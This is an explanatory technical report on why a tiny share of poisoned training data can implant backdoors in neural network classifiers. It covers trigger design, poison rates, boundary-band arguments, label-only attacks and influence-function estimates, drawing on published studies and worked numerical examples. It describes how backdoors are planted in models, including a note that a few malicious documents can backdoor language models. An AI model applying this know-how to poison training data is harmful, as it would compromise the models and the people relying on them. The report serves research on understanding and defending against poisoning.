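# Why a tiny share of poisoned data can implant a backdoor, and what defences miss

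## Poisoned training data, backdoors and the poison rate

Data poisoning means changing or adding training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. It can implant a backdoor, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a poisoned road-sign classifier might recognise ordinary stop signs but classify any stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. Researchers first showed such backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and have since produced them in models that handle text, sound and malware. In some experiments, five poisoned images among fifty thousand were enough to implant a backdoor.

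### From labelled examples to a decision boundary

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one class from a fixed list. In a neural network, the input passes through a series of layers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the two papers that introduced backdoors to image classifiers, describes how each layer multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function. The vector that enters the last layer is the input's *features*. The last layer is linear and computes a score for each class c, w_c · z + b_c, where z is the feature vector and w_c and b_c are the weights for that class. The network returns the class with the highest score.

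Training measures how badly the model's scores fit the label on each of N examples (the loss), then adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the total loss. It does not check whether the labels are correct.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the poisoning literature, illustrates this with a drawing in which the features of stop signs form one cloud of points, those of speed-limit signs form another, and a line runs between them. As a made-up example, suppose the features have two coordinates, with stop signs around (1.5, 0) and speed-limit signs around (−1.5, 0), and the trained model's stop score equals the first coordinate while its speed-limit score equals minus the first coordinate. A typical stop sign then scores 1.5 for "stop" and −1.5 for "speed limit". The scores are equal wherever the first coordinate is zero, and that vertical line is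 the *decision boundary*. With more than two classes, the boundary consists of the inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. An example's *margin* is the score of its correct class minus the highest other score. The margin is 3 for the typical stop sign, close to zero for a faded one near the line, and negative for one on the wrong side.

With two classes, the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 on the boundary and 3.05 at a margin of −3. So if someone relabels a typical stop sign as a speed limit, its loss rises about sixtyfold. Training can then lower the total loss by shifting the boundary towards the relabelled sign, provided the shift reduces that sign's loss by more than it increases the combined loss on all the other examples.

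### General errors, chosen errors and backdoors

People who tamper with labels may be after quite different things, and the word "poisoning" covers all of them.

An attacker can make the classifier fail broadly by relabelling examples throughout the training set, or adding false ones, until the boundary rotates and cuts through the stop-sign cloud. Researchers call this indiscriminate or availability poisoning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that simple relabelling may need to alter a large percentage of the data, and that the damage usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy.

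Targeted poisoning aims more narrowly to make the model misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance, such as the stop sign at one junction. A few falsely labelled training examples that resemble that sign may shift the model's decision boundary around it. The attacker doesn't need to alter the sign, and the model should still classify other stop signs correctly.

A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker adds the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a sticker that adds 4 to the second coordinate, which is near zero for ordinary signs. A stop sign with the sticker then sits at (1.5, 4). If the classifier is changed to subtract half the second coordinate from the stop score and add half of it to the speed-limit score, clean signs keep nearly the same scores. The stop sign with the sticker, however, scores −0.5 for "stop" and 0.5 for "speed limit", so the classifier labels it a speed-limit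 sign. Even a linear classifier can therefore contain a backdoor and still classify clean signs perfectly, though this example does not yet explain how a handful of training examples could produce such weights. The attacker also has to get the sticker onto the sign later. Backdoor attacks are the only ones in NIST's taxonomy that require control of both training and test data.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analyse much the same setup, with two bell-shaped clouds of data and a small third cloud that the trigger has displaced and the attacker has mislabelled. For a single quadratic neuron, a model simple enough to solve exactly, they prove that clean accuracy has no first-order dependence on the poison share. Any change in accuracy shrinks with the square of the share, so a tenfold cut in poison makes the change about a hundred times smaller. Real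 networks and real images need not follow this formula, but it shows why one should not expect clean accuracy to reveal a backdoor.

Experiments support this, at least at high poison rates. Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign detector that misread 90.3% of stop signs carrying a yellow square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared random relabelling with a backdoor on 8,000 training images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, poisoning 10% of the images in each case. For logistic regression, a linear classifier, relabelling cut accuracy from 90.05% to 85.90%. The backdoor left accuracy at 89.80% and sent 98.89% of the triggered test images to the attacker's class. Their random forest, which combines many decision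 trees, tolerated the scattered wrong labels from random relabelling (accuracy fell from 94.75% to 94.40%), but the backdoor's wrong labels shared a pattern, and the attack worked on every triggered image.

### False labels and true ones

The backdoors above use *dirty-label* poisoning, in which the attacker gives altered inputs false labels, such as labelling a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit". In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker alters only the inputs and the labels stay correct. If the attacker adds the sticker to some speed-limit signs in the training set, the model may still learn to treat the sticker as evidence for that class, and a reviewer who checks every label will find nothing wrong.

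Attackers often can't control how their poisoned data is labelled. In NIST's example of malware detection, anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software assigns the label. Attacks that work without changing labels, called clean-label attacks, typically need more poisoned examples than attacks that change them.

### Who can alter the data

The simplest case is an insider. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a single member of a data-collection team who adds a few images to a face-recognition system's training set without knowing the model or the rest of the data.

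Outsiders can also poison training data, because many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. Whoever controls an address at that point decides which picture the user gets. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that many of the domains in such lists had expired and were for sale. They calculated that for $60 a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned pictures. The buyer could not have changed the captions, but could have paired them with unrelated pictures. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. They warned the maintainers of the ten datasets they had studied, and six datasets then adopted integrity checks.

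Gu and colleagues assumed a much stronger attacker, a contractor who trains the whole model for a client. The contractor can choose the training settings or even write the weights directly, and the client sees only a finished model that does well on clean test data. Such an attacker has little reason to keep the poison rate low. Very low rates matter to attackers who can alter some of the data and nothing else. *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026), which reports backdoors at a poison rate of 0.01%, assumes this kind of attacker, but one who also has a small dataset and a pretrained model for preparing the trigger.

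### Measuring success and counting poison

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor attack as one in which the attacker may alter up to a set fraction of the training data, called the budget. The trigger must work on the trained model, and performance on clean inputs must stay about the same. In the paper's example, a model labels a picture of a horse correctly, but labels it a dog once someone adds a small red square.

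Researchers usually check the two requirements with two percentages. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the *target class*, the class the attacker chose. Careful experimenters, such as Khan and Abusager, leave out test inputs that really belong to the target class. Otherwise, with ten equal classes, a model with no backdoor and no errors would show a success rate of 10%. Definitions vary in other ways too. For example, Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the network's confidence exceeded 0.85. Clean accuracy should also be checked in each case, because the convolutional networks of Feng and colleagues lost between 2.2 and 7.6 percentage points in the 0.01% experiments on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs.

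The *poison count*, k, is the number of poisoned examples. The *poison rate*, k/N, is their share of all N training examples. CIFAR-10, a set of small images used in much of this research, has 50,000 training images, so a poison rate of 0.01% means 5 poisoned images. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images, so the same rate means 10.

| Training set | Size (N) | k at 7% | k at 1% | k at 0.05% | k at 0.01% |
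|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3,500 | 500 | 25 | 5 |
| TinyImageNet | 100,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| LAION-400M | about 400 million | 28 million | 4 million | 200,000 | 40,000 |

A very low poison rate can therefore still mean many poisoned images. It is still unsettled whether the rate or the number of poisoned examples determines if a backdoor takes hold. Seddik and Seddik were prompted by evidence that it takes a nearly constant number of malicious documents to backdoor language models of very different sizes.

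Published poison rates also do not always use the same denominator. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) counts clean-label poison as a share of the target class, not of the whole training set. It sets that share at 50% for two standard attacks, because at 10% they succeeded only 48.18% and 1.78% of the time. Half of one CIFAR-10 class is 2,500 images, or 5% of the whole training set. Measured against a single class, five poisoned images equal 0.1% of the 5,000 genuine images in CIFAR-10, while ten equal 2% of the 500 in TinyImageNet.

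### How the reported rates fell

Before 2017, work on poisoning commonly assumed that the attacker supplied about a fifth of the training data, so Gu and colleagues could present the 10% used in their successful MNIST backdoor as low. Feng and colleagues list the lowest rate at which each of nine earlier image attacks passed 90% success. These rates include 7% for BadNets, between 0.3% and 0.57% for a group of five attacks, and 0.05% for Narcissus. They report 0.01% or less for their own attack. On CIFAR-10, 7% is 3,500 images, 0.05% is 25, and 0.01% is 5.

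Poison rates have not fallen as steadily as the list suggests. In 2017, Chen and colleagues needed only 57 poisoned images among about 600,000 face photographs, a rate of roughly 0.01%, for a backdoor triggered by a pair of sunglasses to succeed more than 90% of the time. Five were enough when the backdoor had to respond only to slightly noisy copies of one photograph, a task close to targeted poisoning. These rates can understate the poisons' share of training, because each pass through the data drew 90 images for each of 1,283 people, however many images that person had. If the target person had only 100 images, five poisoned ones would supply about four of that person's 90 draws, and their share of all draws would be several times their share of the full collection. Still, part of the later apparent fall in rates comes from the move to smaller datasets, in which 57 images make up more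 than 0.1%.

Attacks can also work at poison rates below 0.01%. Carlini and colleagues cited earlier attacks that succeeded at 0.001% on uncurated image-and-caption data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example is enough to implant a backdoor.

Low poison rates often fail. In *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), three standard triggers had a success rate of zero on a model that answers questions about pictures when 0.1% of its training data was poisoned. For diffusion models, which generate images, *TooBad* (2026) calls rates of 0.2% to 1% "ultra-low", and the two older attacks it tests against fail entirely below 5%. A rate of 0.01% works only for particular triggers on particular models.

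Neural networks tolerate a great deal of random error in their labels, as Carlini and colleagues point out, so it is odd that a minuscule amount of chosen error can plant a specific mistake. If we treat training examples as votes, this looks impossible. In the two-sign picture, an example with margin m pushes its own margin upwards during training with a force of 1/(1 + e^m). This is about 0.05 for a correct example with a margin of 3 and about 0.95, twenty times as much, for a mislabelled one at −3. Five mislabelled images would then pull as hard as a hundred correct ones, but CIFAR-10 has 49,995 other training images. Why don't these thousands of correct examples outvote the five wrong ones?

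## What it means for a training example to lie near the decision boundary

Most of the 49,995 correct examples may be too far from the decision boundary to matter. If only a few dozen clean examples lie near the stretch of boundary that the attacker wants to move, only those few dozen counteract five wrong labels placed there. Feng and colleagues base their account of low-rate backdoors on this idea. But "near the boundary" can refer to at least four properties of an example, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

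### Four properties that are easy to confuse

An example has a small margin if a trained model scores its correct class and some other class nearly equally. It lies in a region of low density if few training examples, of any class, have similar features. Its true label is ambiguous if competent people would disagree about what it shows, regardless of how a model scores it. It is atypical if it looks unlike most other members of its own class.

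Each property can occur without the other three. Suppose a badly trained classifier's boundary runs through a dense cluster of legible stop signs. The signs along the boundary have small margins but are otherwise ordinary. Or suppose a dataset contains twenty photographs of a reindeer warning sign that closely resemble one another but no other sign. Each photograph lies in a sparse region, yet it is typical of its class and easy to read, and a model may classify it with a large margin.

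Pickups are a case of pure ambiguity, since people may disagree about whether they are cars or trucks. But if a dataset contains thousands of them, all labelled as trucks, a model can learn that rule and classify pickups with confidence. Japanese stop signs, which are red triangles that point downwards, are atypical in a dataset with 2,000 of them and 30,000 octagons. They still have plenty of neighbours, a clear meaning and quite possibly a large margin. Whether a researcher would notice that they are atypical depends on the measure, because they lie far from the average stop sign but close to their nearest neighbours in the class.

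### Counting the examples near the midpoint

The simplest model of two classes hides these differences. Take a single feature and 50,000 examples, half from a class with mean −3 and half from a class with mean +3, each spread around its mean in a bell curve with variance 1. The best boundary is the midpoint, 0. If the means are at −a and +a, the number of examples within a small distance h of the midpoint is roughly

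N × 2h × φ(a), where φ(a) = e^(−a²/2) / √(2π).

With a = 3 and h = 0.1, the strip around the midpoint holds about 45 examples, while a strip of the same width around either class mean holds about 1,990. Five poisoned examples at the midpoint would make up about a tenth of the examples in that strip, although they are only 0.01% of the dataset.

An example at the midpoint has all four properties: its margin is zero, it has few neighbours, it could equally well belong to either class, and it lies three standard deviations from its class mean. But data can also be sparse on the outskirts, away from the boundary. At +6, on the far side of the right-hand class, the strip holds only about 22 examples, half as many as at the midpoint. These examples are just as atypical, but they clearly belong to the right-hand class and have large margins.

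Feng and colleagues define the region between two classes as a *boundary band*. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean feature vectors of the two classes, the band contains every feature vector z for which

|⟨z − (μ₁ + μ₂)/2, μ₁ − μ₂⟩| ≤ ε.

The angle brackets denote the dot product, and ε sets the strip's width. Equivalently, the squared distances from z to the two means differ by at most 2ε. In the example, the left side equals 6|z|, so the strip within 0.1 of the midpoint corresponds to ε = 0.6. The formula does not divide by the distance between the means, so the same ε gives strips of different widths for different pairs of classes. With means at ±2, the strip for ε = 0.6 would extend 0.15 from the midpoint. Feng and colleagues divide by this distance later in the paper, when they show where their trigger sends images.

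The band depends only on class means, so it may not follow the classifier's boundary. With ten classes, the features of an ordinary frog might be equally far from those of the average cat and the average dog. That frog would lie in the cat–dog band even if the classifier recognised it as a frog by a large margin. Feng and colleagues partly address this by also considering the region where the bands of all pairs overlap.

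The band's sparsity comes from a separate assumption about clean data, not from the definition. This assumption, the *density condition*, requires that for every t between 0 and 1, the share of clean examples whose margin is within t of zero, on either side, is at most νt. A larger constant ν allows more clean examples near the boundary. Feng and colleagues use the condition in their proof to bound how much the poisons can reduce clean accuracy.

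To calculate ν, let the classifier's scores be the log-probabilities of the two classes. The scores at position x then differ by 2ax. With means at ±3, this difference is 6x, so an example's margin is within t of zero when the example lies within t/6 of the midpoint. The table shows how much ν depends on the distance between the classes.

| Class means | Examples within 0.1 of the midpoint | Examples on the wrong side of the midpoint | Smallest ν that satisfies the condition |
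|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.000035 |
| ±3 | 45 | 67 | 0.0015 |
| ±2 | 543 | 1,138 | 0.028 |
| ±1 | 2,420 | 7,933 | 0.24 |

Moving the means from ±3 to ±2 puts twelve times as many examples in the strip. At ±1, the midpoint is the most crowded place in the dataset, although labels there are as ambiguous as they can be. An explanation that relies on a nearly empty boundary therefore works only for well-separated classes. ν also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score roughly doubles ν without changing the classifier's answers, so we can infer little about how exposed a model is from a small ν unless we know the scale.

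### Why a few labels can sway a local learner

The argument about sparse regions is easiest to see with a learner that predicts only from nearby training examples. The best-known one, k-nearest neighbours, gives an input the most common label among the k training examples most similar to it. A variant that makes counting easier takes the majority label among all training examples within 0.1 of the input.

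On the dataset with means at ±3, this variant finds about 1,990 examples from the right-hand class around +3 and practically none from the other, so someone would have to relabel 996 of them to change the prediction. Around +0.5, it finds about 88 from the right-hand class and 4 from the left, and relabelling 43 is enough. At the midpoint, the classes tie at about 22 each, so changing a single label can decide the prediction.

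The midpoint is vulnerable because it has little data and because the classes are nearly tied there. At +6, only the lack of data matters, since the learner finds 22 examples, all from the same class. Changing just 12 of their labels would still reverse the prediction because there are so few examples.

A wrong label in a sparse region also affects a wider range of inputs. With k = 1, each training example determines the prediction for every input nearer to it than to any other example, and in one dimension the examples near the midpoint lie about 44 times as far apart as those near a class mean. In ten dimensions, the same drop in density would spread them only about 1.5 times as far apart. However, few clean test inputs fall in a sparse region, so the relabelled example still determines only about one in 50,000 ordinary predictions. To exploit it, an attacker needs a way to move other inputs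 into the region, and in a backdoor attack the trigger can do that.

Unlike local learners, neural networks use the same weights for all inputs, so examples far from the decision boundary can also affect where it lies. Thousands of distant examples can prevent a change near the boundary, and a poisoned example far from the boundary can still move it.

### Changing labels and nothing else

Researchers studied changed labels before they studied backdoors. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, begins its account with Biggio and colleagues, who in 2011 attacked support vector machines with both random label flips and flips chosen to do damage. A support vector machine places the boundary so as to leave the widest possible gap between two classes. Only the examples at the edge of the gap, inside it or on the wrong side determine where the boundary goes, so deleting any other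 example leaves it unchanged. But giving a wrong label to an example deep inside its class can make it one of the examples that determine the boundary.

Biggio and colleagues found that well-chosen label flips could harm even learners designed to be robust. In 2017 Zhao and colleagues extended such attacks to logistic regression and other linear models whose details the attacker did not know. The same year, Zhang and Zhu used game theory to analyse label flips against support vector machines. These attacks caused errors on ordinary inputs and involved no trigger. Researchers proposed defences against them from 2018 onwards.

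In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) implanted backdoors by changing only the labels of training images. They chose labels that would move the weights in roughly the same directions as an ordinary backdoor attack. The victim's model was given images with the trigger only at test time. The table gives their results for a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. An attack succeeds when the network classifies a truck with the trigger as a deer. The clean accuracies are for the wave trigger. Without poisoning, the network's clean accuracy was 92.38%.

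| Changed labels | Clean accuracy | Success, faint wave over the image | Success, patches in four corners | Success, three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.26% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.09% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.73% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.68% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.87% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

The attack depended heavily on which labels were changed. Relabelling randomly chosen trucks as deer took about ten times as many changes to produce a comparable backdoor, and so did relabelling the images that most resembled the trigger pixel by pixel. The network also mattered, since 1,000 changed labels gave only 48.0% success with the wave trigger on a VGG network. Even the smallest number tested, 150, is thirty times the five poisons in the attacks that used the fewest, so label-only backdoors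 are not examples of the puzzle this report addresses. They are still useful for testing the boundary explanation, because the images are unaltered and one can check where the relabelled ones lie.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, checked which trucks lay near deer using DINOv2, a public image model that had never seen the CIFAR-10 labels. For each truck, they found the most similar images in DINOv2's feature space and counted how many were deer. No truck had deer as at least half of its neighbours, whereas 265 dogs had cats as at least half of theirs. The truck-to-deer attack still succeeded more often, although dog-to-cat should have been easier if backdoors depended on images from the overlap between two classes. With 1,500 changed labels, 99.7% of triggered trucks were classified as "deer" and 94.7% of triggered dogs as "cat". Some of the dog errors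 were ordinary confusions, since a clean model also classified 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats.

Dey and Islam then allowed the attacker to change an image's label only if at least a tenth of its neighbours already had the new label. The success rate of the truck-to-deer attack fell from 99.9% to 1.7%. So the attack had relied mostly on relabelling images with hardly any neighbours in the new class, though the rule also left fewer labels to change, which may account for much of the fall.

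This is good evidence that a backdoor doesn't need ambiguous-looking source images, at least at a poison rate of 3%. It is weaker evidence about margins, because a truck that DINOv2 places among other trucks could still have a small margin in the network under attack, which computes different features. Also, only 1,297 of the 1,500 images with changed labels were trucks.

### Does it help to choose which images to poison?

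If boundary examples are unusually influential, poisoning them should be more effective than poisoning random images. Three studies are relevant here, and each selected images by a different property.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023, final version 2024), He, Xing and colleagues used a measure close to the margin. They trained a model on clean data and compared its confidence in each image's true class with its confidence in the target class. They counted an image as a boundary sample if the two differed by at most a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, about 100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images qualified. With only two classes, a gap of 0.2 means confidences of 60% and 40%, and about 30 examples would qualify in the made-up dataset with means at ±3. The measure can also pick out images that aren't near the boundary between the true and target classes. If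 the model wrongly puts nearly all its confidence in a third class, its confidences in the other two are both close to zero, so the image qualifies.

He and colleagues then gave the boundary images a trigger and the target label, trained new models from scratch, and compared the results with those from 100 random images, repeating each experiment five times. On a ResNet-18 without any defence, attacks using boundary images succeeded less often with all four triggers. BadNets succeeded 93.6% of the time with boundary images and 99.9% with random ones. For Blend, which mixes a faint picture into the image, the figures were 86.5% and 89.7%. For two triggers designed to be inconspicuous, they were 73.6% and 76.5% for one, and 95.1% and 97.5% for the other. A further experiment fixed the number of poisons at 50 and changed only the threshold. Without defences, success rose as the threshold was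 loosened to include images further from the boundary.

They had chosen boundary images for another reason, to make the poisons harder to distinguish from the target class, and they mostly succeeded. After Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs possible triggers, the BadNets attack still worked 24.6% of the time with boundary images, compared with 1.1% with random ones. With the Blend attack, however, random images did slightly better after the same defence, at 82.5% against 81.7%.

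Selection made a much larger difference in clean-label attacks. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has only images of the target class. They looked for atypical images, measured by average distance to the 50 nearest neighbours within the class, using features from a model pretrained on other data. The table compares their atypical images with random ones on a ResNet-18 and includes two of the dirty-label results from He and colleagues.

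| Study | Trigger | Poisoned CIFAR-10 images | Success, random images | Success, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues (boundary images, false labels) | BadNets | 100 | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| He and colleagues (boundary images, false labels) | Blend | 100 | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues (atypical images, true labels) | BadNets | 250 | 30.81% | 86.24% |
| Nguyen and colleagues (atypical images, true labels) | Blended | 250 | 28.94% | 44.64% |
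| Nguyen and colleagues (atypical images, true labels) | SIG (a wave pattern) | 250 | 50.28% | 76.35% |
| Nguyen and colleagues (atypical images, true labels) | Narcissus | 25 | 56.16% | 89.65% |

In the Narcissus experiment, Nguyen and colleagues also tried the most typical images. With 25 poisons, the choice of images alone changed the success rate from about 90% to 13.06%. The gains were much smaller on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset. When they poisoned 5% of the target class, atypical images raised the success rate of BadNets from 5.72% to 10.37% and that of SIG from 47.63% to 54.85%.

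These results do not support boundary examples, because the link between how atypical an image is and how hard it is to classify is loose. Atypical images do tend to be harder, but in one CIFAR-10 class the correlation between the atypicality score and a measure of a trained model's error was 0.504, so each explains only about a quarter of the variation in the other.

Wei, He and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Influence-Based Fair Selection for Sample-Discriminative Backdoor Attacks* (2025), choosing poisons only from the most typical images, those closest to their class mean. From this group they used influence functions, which estimate how a change to one training example alters the trained model, to pick the images that should help the trigger most, and they took equal numbers from each class. They gave the poisons false labels, as He and colleagues did in their main experiments.

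Wei and colleagues report that, with 1% of the data poisoned, their method beat all four baselines, including random selection, at every trigger strength they tried. They show the random-selection results only as curves, but they give numbers for a comparison with a method that selects images a model repeatedly learns and then forgets. For a very faint trigger on ImageNet-10, a ten-class set of photographs, that method reached 49.5% and theirs reached 57.5%.

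Their most informative experiment switched parts of the method on and off, using a somewhat stronger trigger. With influence scores for all images, success on ImageNet-10 was 64.49%. Restricting the search to the tenth of images nearest the class means raised it to 68.94%, and taking equal numbers from each class brought it to 70.94%. The gain from restricting the search is slightly odd, because the full search could have picked the same typical images. The influence scores must have ranked some less useful images above them.

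Atypical images made better poisons in one study and typical images in another, probably because the first used true labels and the second used false ones. A network can learn to match a poisoned image to its label using either the image's ordinary content or the trigger. Nguyen and colleagues argue that it relies on the trigger when the ordinary content is of little help. If the label "dog" is true, the network learns almost nothing about the trigger from a typical dog, but more from a strange-looking one. If the label is false, typical images should work better, because an unmistakable horse labelled "dog" leaves the network with only the trigger to go on, whereas a horse that looks half like a dog has other features that fit the label. This would also explain why He and colleagues had weaker results against undefended models, since their boundary images already partly resembled the target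 class.

### Do boundary examples move the boundary least or most?

He et al. recommend poisoning images near the decision boundary because, they argue, such poisons barely change the boundary and so preserve clean accuracy. This seems to conflict with Feng et al., who say that relabelled examples near the boundary change a model's parameters about ten times as much as comparable examples in the interior of a class.

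Part of the conflict disappears once we separate how far the boundary moves from how many clean predictions change. In the dataset with means at ±3, moving the boundary from 0 to 0.1 changes the predictions for about 22 of the 50,000 examples. About 13 of these become wrong and 10 become right, a net loss of roughly 3. With means at ±1, the same move changes more than 1,200 predictions, with a net loss of about 60 correct ones. A boundary in a sparse region can therefore shift noticeably with almost no effect on clean accuracy. The attack by Feng and colleagues also requires this.

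The papers also place different things near the boundary. He et al. select images that lie there before they add a trigger. Feng et al. can start from any image, because they design the trigger to move the image's features into the band. In their attack, the triggered test images land in the same small region as the poisons, so a local change to the boundary is enough to capture them. He et al. use standard triggers, which have to work at test time on images from all over feature space.

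The remaining disagreement is about strength, and a simplified version of a model that He and colleagues analyse shows what that disagreement depends on. Two classes fill discs of radius 1 whose centres lie 6 apart. A support vector machine separates them and must classify every training example correctly. On an axis running from the centre of the first class at 0 to the centre of the second at 6, the clean boundary is at 3. The trigger moves any input by 3 towards the second class, so triggered inputs from the first class lie between 2 and 4, and half of them cross the boundary even without poison.

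An attacker now adds the trigger to one example from the first class and gives it the second class's label. If the example comes from the edge of the first disc, at 1, the trigger moves it to 4. The new boundary lies halfway between the disc's edge and the poisoned example, at 2.5, and about 80% of triggered inputs cross it. If the example comes from the centre of the disc, the trigger moves it to 3, the boundary moves to 2, and all triggered inputs cross it. The example that started near the boundary moves it half as far, as He and colleagues say it should, so the backdoor is weaker.

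A weak trigger reverses the result. If it moves inputs by only 0.5, the example from the centre lands inside its own class. No straight boundary can then classify it as labelled without misclassifying others, and a machine that tolerates a few errors will ignore it when there is enough clean data. The example from the edge lands at 1.5, just outside the disc, and moves the boundary to 1.25, which about 7% of triggered inputs cross. He and colleagues acknowledge this exception, but it is not a reliable guide to real networks, because Wei and colleagues got their best results from typical images even when the trigger was faint.

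Both papers can thus be right about clean accuracy, and the selection experiments don't refute Feng and colleagues, whose claim concerns where the triggered features end up. They do count against the simpler idea that relabelled borderline images make stronger poisons. Whether triggered features gain power from landing in the band is a separate question. Answering it would require keeping the number of poisons and the strength of the trigger fixed while varying only where the features land. The ablation experiments of Feng and colleagues vary the trigger's strength and the number of images used to prepare it, but not where the features land.

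## How far one relabelled example moves a model's parameters

The direct way to test the tenfold figure from Feng and colleagues is to relabel one example at a time, near the boundary or in the interior, and retrain the model. But random choices in training can easily move the parameters more than one label among 50,000 does. Feng and colleagues instead use influence functions, which estimate the parameter shift without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted these from statistics to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The derivation is short, and for simple models it shows how an example's margin is related to the shift.

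### From a zero gradient to a formula

Let θ be the list of a model's parameters and L(θ) its average loss over N training examples. The gradient, ∇L, lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. If training has reached the minimum, at parameters θ̂, the loss is flat there in every direction:

∇L(θ̂) = 0.

Now someone alters one training example, so that its loss changes from ℓ_old to ℓ_new. The average loss becomes L(θ) + (1/N)[ℓ_new(θ) − ℓ_old(θ)], and its minimum lies at some new point θ̂ + Δ. The gradient must be zero there too:

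∇L(θ̂ + Δ) + (1/N)[∇ℓ_new(θ̂ + Δ) − ∇ℓ_old(θ̂ + Δ)] = 0.

If Δ is small, the first term is approximately ∇L(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. Since ∇L(θ̂) is zero, only HΔ remains. The second term is approximately g/N, where g is the bracket evaluated at the old parameters, or in other words the gradient that the alteration adds. The error in this step is of the order of Δ/N, a product of two small numbers, so we can drop it. That leaves HΔ + g/N ≈ 0, or

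Δ ≈ −H⁻¹g / N.

The inverse Hessian divides the push in each direction by the curvature in that direction. Where curvature is high, a small move raises the loss on the other examples enough to cancel the push. Koh and Liang describe this as the "resistance" of the other training points. The same formula covers adding an example, where g is its gradient, and removing one, where g is minus its gradient. Koh and Liang also showed that attackers can use such estimates to decide how to alter training data.

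### Changing a label in logistic regression

Logistic regression on fixed features is what remains of a two-class network if its earlier layers are frozen and only the last one learns. It gives an example with features x the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ·x)) of having label 1. The gradient of its loss is (p − y)x, where y is the label. With label 0 the gradient is px, and with label 1 it is (p − 1)x. Changing the label from 0 to 1 therefore changes the gradient by

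(p − 1)x − px = −x.

The probability has cancelled out. An example deep inside class 0, with p = 0.001, goes from a gradient of 0.001x to one of −0.999x. An example on the boundary goes from 0.5x to −0.5x. Both changes equal −x, so in both cases the estimated shift is

Δ ≈ H⁻¹x / N.

With more than two classes, relabelling an example from class a to class b adds x to the gradient for a's weights and subtracts x from the gradient for b's weights. As with two classes, this change does not depend on the margin.

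The direction of x can greatly affect how far relabelling an example moves the parameters. Suppose N = 50,000 and there are two parameters, with a curvature of 0.1 along the first axis and 0.001 along the second. Relabelling an example of length 1 that points along the first axis moves the first parameter by 1/(50,000 × 0.1) = 0.0002. If the example points along the second axis, the second parameter moves by 1/(50,000 × 0.001) = 0.02, a hundred times as far.

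When an attacker adds a falsely labelled example instead of relabelling an existing one, the margin matters because there is no old gradient to subtract. The added gradient is (p − 1)x, which is almost −x for an example deep inside class 0 and −x/2 for one on the boundary. The gradient from a boundary example is therefore about half as large as that from an interior example of the same length.

### Where the boundary enters

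The boundary does affect the shift, but through the Hessian. For logistic regression,

H = (1/N) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where xxᵀ is a matrix that has curvature only along x. The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an example on the boundary, 0.045 at a margin of 3 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. A correct, confident example thus adds almost nothing to the curvature, and a dataset with few examples near the boundary has low curvature overall. Relabelling any example then has more effect, wherever that example lies.

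We can calculate the size of this effect for the made-up dataset with one feature and class means at ±a. The score is b + wx, so the boundary is at x = −b/w, and the best fit has b = 0 and w = 2a. The entry for b in the feature vector is 1 for every example, so relabelling any left-hand example as right-hand raises b by 1 divided by the sum of p(1 − p) over the dataset.

| Class means | Sum of p(1 − p) over 50,000 examples | Estimated change in b from one relabelling | Estimated movement of the boundary |
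|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| ±3 | 52 | 0.019 | 0.0032 |
| ±2 | 857 | 0.0012 | 0.00029 |
| ±1 | 5,620 | 0.00018 | 0.00009 |

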